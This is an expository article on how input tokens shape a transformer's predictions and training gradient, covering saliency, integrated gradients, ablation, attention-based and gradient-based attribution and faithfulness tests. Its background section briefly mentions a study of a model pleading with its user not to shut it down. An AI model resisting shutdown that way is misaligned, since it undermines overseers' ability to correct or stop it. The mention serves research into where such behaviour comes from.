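# How input tokens influence a transformer's output and its training gradient

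## Background: two questions about one token

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It takes in the text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers often want to know how much one token matters, either to what a trained model predicts or to what a model learns when it trains on a text containing that token. The *output influence* of a token is how much it changes a chosen prediction while the model stays fixed. Its *gradient influence* is how much it changes the training gradient, the long list of numbers that a training step uses to adjust the model.

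The sentence "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" illustrates both questions. The first is how much "Water" adds to the probability of "hydrogen" when a trained model is given the first four words. The second is how much "Water" contributes to the change in the model that results from training on the whole sentence.

People study output influence to explain a model's answer. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page on attribution, mentions finding out why a model generated a specific word and checking whether it relies improperly on demographic details. Gradient influence matters to people who want to know what a model learned from a text. For instance, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) wanted to find out whether a model's plea to its user not to shut it down combines passages from the training data or draws on something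 more general.

### How a transformer turns tokens into a prediction

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the transformer as the standard architecture for large language models. Before the transformer runs, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. Suppose that each word of the water sentence is one token, so that $x_1$ is "Water" and $x_7$ is "oxygen". For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a vector of $d$ numbers stored as one row of a large table, and combines it with information about the token's position. In the original 2017 transformer, $d$ was 512.

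From then on, each position has its own vector, and a stack of a dozen to about a hundred blocks revises it. Each block contains an attention layer and a feedforward layer. Both layers compute an update from the current vector and add it back in. Because every layer adds to the vector, researchers picture it as a stream running up through the model and call it the residual stream.

The feedforward layer works on one position at a time, so information crosses between positions only through attention. An attention layer contains several heads. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Position $i$ then collects values from the positions up to and including itself:

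$$h_i=\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The better the query at $i$ fits the key at $j$, the more of $v_j$ ends up at $i$. The condition $j\le i$ means that information flows only forwards through the text. The model predicts "hydrogen" at position 4, where the current token is "of". Any information about water it uses there must have come from position 1 by attention, either directly or through "is" and "composed". No information can come from "oxygen", which comes later.

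After the last block, the model multiplies the vector at each position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits $u$ into probabilities:

$$p(w)=\frac{\exp(u_w)}{\sum_{w'}\exp(u_{w'})}$$

In a later draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) work this through for a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities have to add up to one, an earlier token that raises the logit of "the" lowers the probability of "all", even if the logit of "all" stays the same.

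### How a training text changes the weights

A training text supplies its own correct answers. At position $t$ the correct answer is the token $x_{t+1}$ that the text really contains, and the cross-entropy loss there is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. In the four-word example the loss is about 0.81 if the text goes on with "all" and about 2.5 if it goes on with "that". The next prediction then starts from the true token, whatever the model had predicted, a practice known as teacher forcing. One pass over the seven tokens of the water sentence therefore yields six predictions, and the loss on the text is the sum of their losses:

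$$L(x,\theta)=-\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\log p_\theta(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the model's weights and $T$ for the number of tokens. Jurafsky and Martin average the loss over positions, whereas Grosse and colleagues sum it. For a text of fixed length, the choice only rescales the loss, but deleting a token complicates the average because it also changes the divisor.

Most tokens enter this sum in two ways. "Hydrogen" is a *target token* at position 4, where it is the correct answer, and a *context token* at positions 5 and 6, where the model uses it to predict "and" and "oxygen". The last word, "oxygen", is only a target. It cannot affect any prediction in the sentence, but the loss depends on it. "Water" is only context because nothing precedes it. It would also be a target if the model placed a start marker before the text, or if the sentence appeared inside a longer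 text, as is common in training data. When Grosse and colleagues searched for training text that contributed to a model's ability to complete this sentence, the top result was a passage about hydrogen cars with the sentence in the middle, so "Water" was also a target there.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from the loss back through the blocks and produces the derivative of $L$ with respect to every weight. Together those derivatives form the training gradient, $\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$. In plain gradient descent the weights then take one small step against it:

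$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Real training runs combine the gradients of many texts and usually rescale the result before stepping, but a text still changes the weights through its gradient. Prompting a finished model with the same text changes the context and the activations (the intermediate vectors) but not the weights, as Jurafsky and Martin point out.

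### The two influences in symbols

Let $x'$ be the text $x$ with token $i$ changed. There are several ways to change a token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes removing it. *Pair the Dots* (2020) replaces it with a different token. Grosse and colleagues erase a context token by setting its embedding to zero, though they acknowledge that they found no formulation that satisfied them. These methods are all reasonable but can give different scores, so a token's score always depends on an assumption about what would have been there instead.

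The output influence of token $i$ on the prediction at position $t$ is

$$O_{i,t}(y)=\log p_\theta(y\mid x_{\le t})-\log p_\theta(y\mid x'_{\le t})$$

where $y$ is the next token of interest and $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to position $t$. In the water example $i=1$, $t=4$ and $y$ is "hydrogen". Suppose a model gives "hydrogen" a probability of 0.5 after "Water is composed of" and 0.05 after "Air is composed of". The output influence of "Water", measured against "Air", is then $\log 10$, or about 2.3. A negative value would mean that the token works against the prediction. For any token that comes after position $t$ the value is zero.

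Ablation methods measure this difference by running the model again on the altered text, while saliency methods use derivatives to approximate the effect of small changes. Many of these methods use a probability or a logit instead of the log-probability, which affects the measured size of the difference. A fall from 0.5 to 0.25 and a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 are the same size in log-probability, but the first is 25 times as large in probability.

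The gradient influence of token $i$ is the corresponding difference between two training gradients:

$$\Gamma_i=\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)-\nabla_\theta L(x',\theta)$$

Both gradients are computed at the same weights $\theta$, but the next training step would differ. If $x'$ is "Air is composed of hydrogen and oxygen", the first word changes in the context of all six predictions, so any of the six loss terms can contribute to $\Gamma_i$.

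Output influence is a single number about a single prediction, while gradient influence is a vector with one entry for every weight. For the largest model that Grosse and colleagues studied, that vector would have 52 billion entries, though in practice they restricted their calculations to the feedforward layers. Nobody can read such a vector directly. Its length measures how much the update changed, but not whether the change affects chemistry or spelling. A more useful score measures how far the vector points along a particular direction in the space of weights.

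The usual way to choose a direction is to choose a *query*, a prompt and an answer whose origin in the training data someone wants to trace. Let $f(\theta)$ be the log-probability of the answer given the prompt. A small gradient step on the text $x$ changes $f$ by approximately $-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$. Subtracting the same expression for $x'$ gives a score for the token:

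$$S_i=-\eta\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^\top\,\Gamma_i$$

A positive score means training on the original text raises the log-probability of the answer more, or lowers it less, than training on the altered text would. Influence functions, which Grosse and colleagues use, work the same way but first adjust the query's gradient for the curvature of the loss.

A token in a training text thus has a separate score for each query. "Water" may matter a good deal for the prompt "Water is composed of" and hardly at all for a prompt about the first president of the United States. A token can also have several scores for one query. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) scores each training token against each query token, so "Water" would have one score for "hydrogen" and another for "oxygen". Summing over the query's tokens gives the kind of score that Grosse and colleagues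 report, which covers the whole query. A word that helps with "hydrogen" and hurts "oxygen" could have a total score near zero.

### Two meanings of "gradient-based"

Some methods for measuring each kind of influence are called "gradient-based", but the term means different things in the two literatures. Ferrando and colleagues use it for methods that differentiate an output, such as a logit, with respect to the embeddings of the input tokens. Grosse and colleagues use it for methods that estimate the effect of training data from the sensitivity of the weights, rather than by retraining the model on altered data.

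Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) compare the two in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Feature attribution, as they call it, uses $\nabla_x f(x)$, the gradient of an output with respect to the input, to explain a finished model without altering its parameters. Data attribution uses gradients of the loss with respect to the weights to trace behaviour back to training. They argue that the two share techniques and differ mainly in perspective. That seems right for the calculus, since backpropagation can compute either set of derivatives. The two gradients still answer different questions, because the first describes how a prediction responds to a change in the text and the second describes how the loss responds to a change in the model.

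A study can also address the two questions in sequence. *Pair the Dots* first identifies the salient tokens in a test input, then estimates how individual training examples affected that saliency, and finally alters single tokens in the training examples.

The two questions are easiest to confuse at the embedding table, because its rows are weights that training adjusts. The derivative of the training loss with respect to the embedding of "Water" is part of the training gradient. A saliency method also takes a derivative with respect to that embedding, but of one chosen output instead of the summed loss, and it does not update the embedding. The gradient for that row is also only a small part of how "Water" influences the training gradient. Changing the word can alter the derivatives for the attention and feedforward matrices in every block, at every position that information about the word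 reaches.

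## Measuring how input tokens influence one output

To measure how input tokens influence an output, researchers first choose an output quantity, because this choice affects the scores from every method. They can then differentiate that quantity with respect to the input, change the text and rerun the model, or trace vectors from layer to layer.

### Logits and log-probabilities

Ferrando and colleagues list both logits and probabilities as common choices, and the choice can change more than the size of a score. If $u_w$ is the logit of word $w$, the log-probability of $y$ has the derivative

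$$\nabla\log p(y)=(1-p(y))\Big(\nabla u_y-\sum_{w\neq y}\frac{p(w)}{1-p(y)}\,\nabla u_w\Big)$$

The sum is the average change in the logits of the rival words, weighted by their probabilities. A log-probability score therefore measures how much a token raises the logit of $y$ relative to those of its rivals, while a logit score measures only the change in the logit of $y$. A token that raises every logit by the same amount has a positive logit score but a log-probability score of zero, because the predicted probabilities stay the same.

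The opposite happens when a token raises only the logit of a competing output token. If an earlier token in "So long and thanks for" raised the logit of "the" from −0.1 to 0.9, its influence on the logit of "all" would be zero, but its influence on the log-probability of "all" would be −0.23, because the probability of "all" would fall from 0.56 to 0.44.

The factor $1-p(y)$ affects comparisons of scores across predictions. When $p(y)$ is 0.99, it shrinks every derivative to a hundredth of the bracketed value, so all the tokens look unimportant when the model is most certain. It doesn't change the ranking of tokens within a prediction. Some researchers avoid the choice by using the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have", which equals the difference between their log-probabilities because the softmax denominator cancels.

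Whichever quantity is differentiated, it has to come from a single position. In a causal transformer, the gradient of a loss summed over a whole text also includes the losses of later tokens, which brings it closer to the training gradient. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares the two kinds of derivative for choosing which neurons to alter when removing knowledge from a model. On TOFU, a benchmark for unlearning, derivatives of single predictions averaged 0.770, against 0.756 for the summed loss and 0.720 for neurons chosen at random. The test concerns neurons rather than input tokens, and the gap between the two derivatives is small, but they are clearly different measurements.

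### Derivatives with respect to the embeddings

Let $e_i$ be the embedding of token $i$ and $F$ the chosen output quantity. One backward pass from $F$ gives the derivative $\partial F/\partial e_i$ for every token at once. Each derivative is a vector of $d$ numbers, and the simplest saliency score is its length, known as the gradient norm:

$$\text{saliency}_i=\Big\lVert\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\Big\rVert$$

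*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this length is the largest change in $F$, per unit of distance, that a tiny shift of the embedding can cause. That shift may not move the embedding towards that of any real word. The length also has no sign, so the score cannot show whether "Water" helps or hurts the prediction of "hydrogen".

Gradient times input restores the sign by scoring each token with the dot product $e_i\cdot\partial F/\partial e_i$. If $F$ were linear in the embedding, this score would equal the drop in $F$ from setting the embedding to zero. In a transformer, the score only extrapolates from the slope at the current embedding, and it can be badly wrong if the slope changes on the way to zero.

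Integrated gradients, which dates from 2017, deals with this by averaging the slope along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline input $\tilde e$, such as all zeros, to the real input $e$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(e_i-\tilde e_i)\cdot\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_i}\big(\tilde e+\lambda(e-\tilde e)\big)\,d\lambda$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to the integral of the total rate of change of $F$ along the path, which is $F(e)-F(\tilde e)$. This is the completeness property. If the log-probability of "hydrogen" is −9 at the baseline and −0.7 after "Water is composed of", the scores of the four words must add up to 8.3. How that total is split between the words depends on the baseline and the path. Points along the path are mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any text, and the model's behaviour there may have little relation to its behaviour on language.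 The method also takes more compute, because each point on the path needs its own forward and backward pass. Liu and colleagues used 20 points when they ran it as a comparison.

### Jacobian Scopes

The methods so far explain one number, usually the logit of one word, but a model predicts a whole distribution, and several next words are often acceptable. Liu and colleagues start from the final vector $z$ at the predicting position, which the unembedding matrix $W$ turns into logits, $u=Wz$. The matrix $J_i=\partial z/\partial e_i$ describes how each entry of $z$ changes with each entry of $e_i$, the embedding of input token $i$. Computing the full matrix would take $d$ backward passes, one for each entry of $z$. They instead pick one direction $r$ and compute $\lVert r^\top J_i\rVert$, which takes one backward pass.

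Semantic Scope sets $r$ to the row of $W$ for a target word, so it computes the gradient norm of that word's logit. In a demonstration on LLaMA-3.2 1B, it traced the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope concerns the whole distribution. The natural measure of change is the KL divergence between the original distribution and the one after a small shift $\delta$ of the embedding. Its first derivative is always zero, because the divergence has its minimum at no shift at all. The leading term is quadratic:

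$$\mathrm{KL}\approx\tfrac12\,\delta^\top J_i^\top G\,J_i\,\delta,\qquad G=W^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)W$$

The matrix $G$ depends only on $W$ and the predicted probabilities, so computing it requires no further passes through the network. Fisher Scope uses the leading eigenvector of $G$, the direction in which a small movement of $z$ changes the predicted distribution most. Liu and colleagues recommend Fisher Scope for tasks like translation. When LLaMA-3.2 3B translated Dante, the word "world" traced back to "mondo", while a phrase without a word-for-word equivalent traced back to several source words.

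Temperature Scope uses the direction of $z$, so it measures what lengthens or shortens the vector. Lengthening $z$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and sharpens the distribution, so the score reflects the model's confidence. When LLaMA-3.2 continued a chaotic series of numbers, the most influential inputs were earlier stretches that resembled the latest one. For a random walk, they were mostly recent numbers. The first few tokens also had raised scores, which Liu and colleagues attribute to attention sinks, the tendency of many heads to attend heavily to the start of a text.

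The researchers tested the scores by setting the embeddings of the top-ranked 5, 10 and 20 per cent of tokens to zero and measuring how far the log-probability of the correct next word fell. A larger fall suggests a better ranking. They used six models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets, LAMBADA, which tests prediction of a passage's last word, and a set of German–English translations. The best Scope significantly beat the best older method in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, though some margins were narrow. For LLaMA-3.2 3B on LAMBADA, the combined fall was 1.17 for Fisher Scope, 1.12 for gradient times input, 0.69 for integrated gradients and 0.23 for random choices. For Gemma-3 4B on translation, integrated gradients did better than the best Scope, with a combined fall of 1.34 compared with 1.20.

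Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though the test scores only the correct word and neither method uses any information about it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the tokens that change the whole output distribution are largely the ones its likely predictions depend on. If so, a user can find the important context without knowing the right answer.

### When a token matters but its derivative is near zero

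Suppose a prompt mentions Japan twice and then asks for the country's capital. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 when the first and second mentions are present and 0 when they are absent, and let the score for "Tokyo" be $F=\min(1,a+b)$, so one mention is enough for the full score. When both are present, a small change to either mention leaves $F$ at 1. The gradient norm and gradient times input are therefore zero for both mentions, even though removing the pair would lower $F$ from 1 to 0.

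This effect is called saturation, and integrated gradients handles it well in this example. On the path from an input with neither mention to one with both, $F$ rises over the first half and stays flat over the second, so each mention scores 0.5 and the total is 1, as completeness requires. But removing one mention at a time does no better than the derivatives, because the other mention still supplies the answer.

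Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *GIM*, found a related effect inside attention. Suppose a head gives three positions the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1. If something lowers the first position's attention score (the number that goes into the softmax), the softmax shifts weight to the second position, which carries the same value, and the output is still 1. The derivative shows the same cancellation:

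$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_j}=\alpha_j\Big(g_j-\sum_k\alpha_k g_k\Big),\qquad g_k=\frac{\partial F}{\partial\alpha_k}$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention score of position $j$, $\alpha_j$ is its weight after the softmax, and $g_k$ is the gain in $F$ per unit of extra weight on position $k$. In the example $g$ is 1, 1 and 0, and its weighted average is 1, so the derivative with respect to the attention score is zero at both positions that supply the output. The attention score depends on the query and the key, but a token's embedding also feeds its value vector, and the derivative through the value vector is 0.5. Redistribution therefore hides part of a token's influence without necessarily reducing its saliency to zero.

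The effect occurs in real models. Edin and colleagues ablated the two largest attention scores of a head in LLaMA-3.2 1B, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects.

The GIM method leaves the forward pass unchanged and modifies backpropagation in three places. It recomputes the attention softmax at a higher temperature, which spreads the weights over more positions and makes exact cancellation less likely. It also treats the scaling factor in layer normalisation as a constant. Finally, it halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two variables, such as an attention weight and a value.

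Edin and colleagues tested GIM on seven models and six datasets by removing top-ranked tokens one after another and averaging the relative fall in the output, a measure called comprehensiveness. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, LLaMA-3.1 8B scored 0.69 with GIM, 0.50 with integrated gradients and 0.46 with gradient times input. AttnLRP, an earlier method that also modifies backpropagation, reached 0.65. But integrated gradients beat GIM on Gemma-2 2B (0.47 against 0.42), and AttnLRP beat it on Qwen-2.5 1.5B (0.61 against 0.51). Edin and colleagues say they cannot establish that the improvement comes from correcting the redistribution, because a higher temperature changes the gradients in other ways too.

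Edin and colleagues argue that a redundant token should still get a high score, and they compare the case to a firing squad. If two soldiers each fire a fatal shot, both are responsible, even though either shot alone would have killed the prisoner. That argument is convincing if the aim is to list what the model used. But zero is the correct score for predicting what would happen without one particular mention of Japan.

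Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, respond to vanishing derivatives by adding second-order terms. The score of token $i$ is

$$A_i=M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma K_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the attention flow that ends at the prediction. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the log-probability using the Hessian, the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to the embeddings. That matrix is too large to write out in full, so the method multiplies it by random vectors and averages the results. $K_i$ is the KL divergence between the predicted distributions before and after masking the token. Both $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are set to 0.5.

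Curvature helps where the slope is zero but the function bends, as at the top of a hill, but not on a plateau, where the second derivative is also zero. Pramanik and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function $\log(1+e^s)$ at very negative $s$, but at $s=-10$ its first and second derivatives are both about 0.00005. Only HETA's masking term would capture a large change there, and masking is a form of ablation, which needs a forward pass for each token. In the Japan example, masking one mention changes nothing, so HETA would also give zero. HETA uses more time and memory than ordinary gradients. For LLaMA-3.1 70B, Pramanik and colleagues computed the second-order terms in the last six layers only.

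### Ablation

Ablation directly measures the effect of a finite change. Leave-one-out removes one token at a time and records how much the output falls, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens needs 1,000 forward passes plus the original one. The calculation involves no approximation, but the result depends on how the token is removed. Deleting a token shifts every later token to a new position, and a zero vector in its place is not the embedding of any word. Edin and colleagues replace the token with a space.

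A fourth option is to average over everything that could have stood there. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, define a token's score as the logarithm of a ratio. The numerator is the probability of the response given the full prompt. The denominator is its probability given the prompt with that one token unknown:

$$D=\sum_{x'_i}P(\text{response}\mid x'_i,\text{rest})\;P(x'_i\mid\text{rest})$$

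The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. For "Water is composed of", it includes "Air" and "Glass", each weighted by how well it fits the other three words. A language model predicts only forwards, so Shilpika and colleagues use Bayes' rule to calculate the second factor from the model's next-token probabilities.

This removes the arbitrary replacement, but it also caps each token's score at $-\log P(x_i\mid\text{rest})$, because the true token is one of the terms in $D$. If the rest of the prompt gives a token a probability of 90 per cent, its score is at most about 0.1, however much the response depends on it. The second half of a familiar name, for example, would score close to zero.

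Removing tokens in random groups can reveal the influence of redundant tokens, which leave-one-out misses. In the Japan example, keeping the first mention raises $F$ from 0 to 1 if the second is absent and makes no difference if it is present, so its average effect is 0.5. Researchers remove many random subsets, fit a linear model that predicts the output from which parts are present, and use its coefficients as the scores. But they have to fit a new model for every text, typically with 32 to 256 ablations.

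Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace this with a method, AT2, that learns once and then works on new texts. It uses attention weights as clues to what ablation would show:

$$\tau_i=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(i)$$

$A_{\ell h}(i)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to token $i$, averaged over the words of the response. The coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ is the weight given to that head. Each token of a training example was masked with probability one half, and the probability of the response was then measured. This was repeated 32 times, and the coefficients were fitted so that the summed scores of the unmasked tokens tracked the measured probabilities.

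Some heads are much more useful than others. When Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about a kicker's shortest field goal, one head in layer 19 attended to the numbers 27, 21 and 25, the distances in its answer. Two other heads attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the match report.

Training AT2 on 2,000 examples takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, the same as running 32 ablations on each of 2,000 texts. Once trained, AT2 takes less than half the time of one forward pass per text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested it on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with tasks such as summarising news, and on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where they traced answers to the model's written thoughts. AT2 performed about as well as linear models refitted to each text with many ablations, and it beat gradient norms and a plain average of attention weights. They also used the scores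 to cut unimportant passages from the context of Hotpot QA, a question-answering dataset, and the answers improved.

Both measures of quality used to evaluate AT2 come from ablation, which AT2 also learned to predict. That is fair if ablation is the effect one cares about, but the comparison with gradient norms, which approximate the effects of very small changes, favors AT2 partly because AT2 and the test define influence the same way.

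### Following information through the layers

Attention weights are a misleading measure of influence, even though the model already computes them and they show how strongly each position draws on every other. A head can give a large weight to a position whose value vector is close to zero, so that position adds almost nothing to the head's output. Different weights can also produce the same output. With the values 1, 1 and 0 from the earlier example, the weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give an output of 1, and so do the weights 0.9, 0.1 and 0.

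*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in long texts, different sets of attention weights can give a head exactly the same output. If a value vector has 64 entries, the head's output puts 64 constraints on the weights, and the requirement that they sum to one adds another. With more than 65 tokens there are more weights than constraints, so infinitely many sets of weights give the same output. In BERT, a 2018 transformer with heads of this size, Brunner, Liu and colleagues separated the part of attention that affects the output from the part that does not. For texts of up to 64 tokens, the part that affects the output was identical to the full attention, and the correlation between them fell as texts grew longer. In the middle layers, the full attention had a peak on separator tokens that was absent from the part that affects the output. The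 proof shows that a large weight alone is no evidence of a large effect, though it does not show that the model's queries and keys could have produced the alternative weights.

Depth adds another difficulty. By the tenth layer, the vector at the position of "composed" also contains information from "Water" and "is", so attention to that position is attention to a mixture. Attention rollout, a method from 2020, tries to undo the mixing. It assumes that each vector is a weighted average of the vectors in the layer below,

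$$x_i^{l}=\sum_j c_{ij}^{l}\,x_j^{l-1},\qquad\sum_j c_{ij}^{l}=1$$

and takes the coefficients from the attention weights. Multiplying the matrices of coefficients, $M^l=C^l\cdots C^1$, gives the share of each input token in each vector at layer $l$. The assumption leaves out the feedforward layers and the sizes of the value vectors. Rollout also has no target word, so its scores are the same for "hydrogen" as for any other prediction at that position.

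*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALTI-Logit, which measures how much each input token contributes to the logit of a particular output word. The logit is the final residual stream vector times the word's column of the unembedding matrix. Because the residual stream is a sum, the logit splits exactly into one contribution from each layer. An attention layer's contribution splits further into one part for each position it reads from. ALTI-Logit then divides each part among the input tokens according to their shares in the vector at that position. It computes these shares with ALTI, which measures how close each incoming vector is to the layer's output instead of using attention weights.

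In one example, the model predicts "time", and two vectors in one layer add 10 and 4 to that word's logit. If the input token "upon" makes up half of the first vector and a quarter of the second, it contributes $10\times\frac12+4\times\frac14=6$ to the logit. Subtracting the token's contribution to another candidate word's logit gives a contrastive score, which shows why the model preferred one word to the other, for example "has" to "have".

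ALTI-Logit misses two kinds of influence. It divides only the attention layers' contributions to the logit among the input tokens, so it doesn't assign the feedforward layers' direct contributions to any token. It also treats the attention weights as fixed, so a token that shifts a head's attention to other tokens, without passing on much of its own value, gets little credit for the change.

Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on GPT-2 and other small models, using pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. They checked whether the top scores fell on the word that determines the correct grammar, such as the subject of a verb. ALTI-Logit identified that word more often than gradient norms, gradient times input or erasing tokens did, and its advantage was clearest when the word was far from the verb. This is evidence that the scores are sensible, but it assumes that the model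 relies on the same word a grammarian would. If the model had learned a shortcut instead, a method that correctly identified the shortcut would score badly.

### Testing faithfulness

Researchers call a score faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. The usual tests remove tokens. If the scores are faithful, removing the highest-scoring tokens should make the prediction much worse, and keeping only those tokens should preserve it. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, with tokens removed by setting their embeddings to zero. The table shows the result of keeping only the top tokens minus the result of removing them, so higher is better. The paper's method, LTP, carries the target word's unembedding vector backwards through a linear approximation of the network.

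| Method | Factual sentences (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD v2.0) | Film reviews (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Gradient norm | 10.8 | −3.3 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times input | 8.7 | 29.2 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.6 | 61.6 | 11.1 |
| Attention rollout | 2.5 | 28.9 | 7.1 |
| Mean attention | 19.2 | 72.4 | 11.5 |
| LTP | 28.1 | 74.8 | 30.2 |

Mean attention, the plain average over heads, beat rollout and all three derivative methods on every dataset, despite the theoretical objections to attention weights. This may not carry over to other models, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that it did quite poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. The order of the derivative methods also changes, with integrated gradients well ahead of gradient times input here but well behind it for LLaMA-3.2 3B on LAMBADA. It therefore helps to test a method on the model and task at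 hand before choosing it.

The test can also favour the wrong method. Soft-NS, a test from 2023, keeps each word with a probability equal to the score the method gave it, then measures how close the prediction stays to the original. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) point out that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text, which usually leads to a better prediction. On IMDb reviews with a LLaMA model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while saliency kept 21 and integrated gradients 18. Random scores ranked second of eight methods, with a Soft-NS result of 0.132, compared with 0.087 for saliency. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first with 0.138 and kept 62 words on average.

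Their correction raises every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each method so that all methods keep the same expected share of the words. They then repeat the test for shares from 5 to 95 per cent. On both LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, random scores dropped to last place on average, and no method was best throughout. On the companion test, Soft-NC, which removes the high-scoring words, random scores still beat saliency on one of the two models and raw attention on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when more than half the text remained.

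Pramanik and colleagues report a Soft-NC score of 10.3 for HETA with GPT-J 6B on a dataset of long-range word associations, compared with 2.05 for the next best method, but they did not control for how much text each method keeps or removes. They also built 2,000 paragraphs that join an irrelevant story to a science passage containing the answer, and measured how much of each method's score fell on the science passage. HETA also came first on this measure. They define the measure as a difference between shares of a total of 1, so it cannot exceed 1, yet they report values up to 5.10. HETA may still rank first, but these problems make the size of its lead hard to interpret.

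Removing tokens also produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, and a model may fail on them for that reason alone. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for faithfulness: scores must predict the effects of an intervention, and the intervention must produce inputs similar to those used in training. Gradients fail the first condition because they describe much smaller changes than swapping a word, and perturbation methods fail the second. One remedy is to train on masked contexts, but this doesn't help with a model that has already been trained without them.

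How well derivatives predict the effects of ablation also depends on which tokens the comparison includes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compares integrated gradients with measured ablation effects on Gemma-4-E4B-it and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token in a response, probably because most tokens have scores near zero, where noise dominates. If so, a high score is more informative than a small difference between two low scores.

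All these tests treat the text before the prediction as given, which is a problem when the model wrote much of that text itself. If a model copies a fact from the prompt into its reasoning and then answers from the reasoning, attributing the answer directly will identify the reasoning as the source and largely miss the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead attributes each generated step to the text before it and follows the links back to the prompt. On LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, with two datasets, two deletion measures and five underlying attribution methods, this method beat direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 11 per cent on average.

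## How tokens enter the training gradient

A transformer uses the same weights at every position in a text, so every position adds its own term to the training gradient. The term at a token's position combines information from earlier tokens with errors from later predictions, and the term that trains the model to predict that token usually comes from the position before it. The term at a token's position is therefore not the same as that token's influence on the gradient.

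### One term for each position

Most of a transformer's weights belong to linear layers, which multiply a vector by a matrix. A feedforward layer contains two such matrices, and an attention head uses others to compute its queries, keys and values. Let $M$ be one of these matrices, $s_i$ its input at position $i$ and $o_i=Ms_i$ its output. The weight $M_{rc}$ multiplies entry $c$ of the input and adds the result to entry $r$ of the output, and it does this at every position. By the chain rule, the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight is

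$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M_{rc}}=\sum_i\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_{i,r}}\,s_{i,c}$$

The vector $b_i=\partial L/\partial o_i$ is the backward signal at position $i$, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in the layer's output there. For the whole matrix, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial M}=\sum_{i=1}^{T}b_i\,s_i^\top$$

Each term is an outer product, the table of products of each entry of $b_i$ with each entry of $s_i$. If $b_i$ is (0.5, 0) and $s_i$ is (2, −1), the term has the rows (1, −0.5) and (0, 0).

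Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, use this formula to work out what a training step stores. After one step of plain gradient descent, the layer's output for a new input $s$ changes by

$$-\eta\sum_i(s_i\cdot s)\,b_i$$

The term at position $i$ therefore has a large effect on a new text only if the layer receives an input from that text that overlaps with $s_i$. When the overlap is positive, the step moves the output in the direction opposite to $b_i$, which lowers the loss. Katz and colleagues call this process "imprint and shift". The update to the first feedforward matrix adds or subtracts copies of the inputs, and the update to the second moves the layer's output towards the target token.

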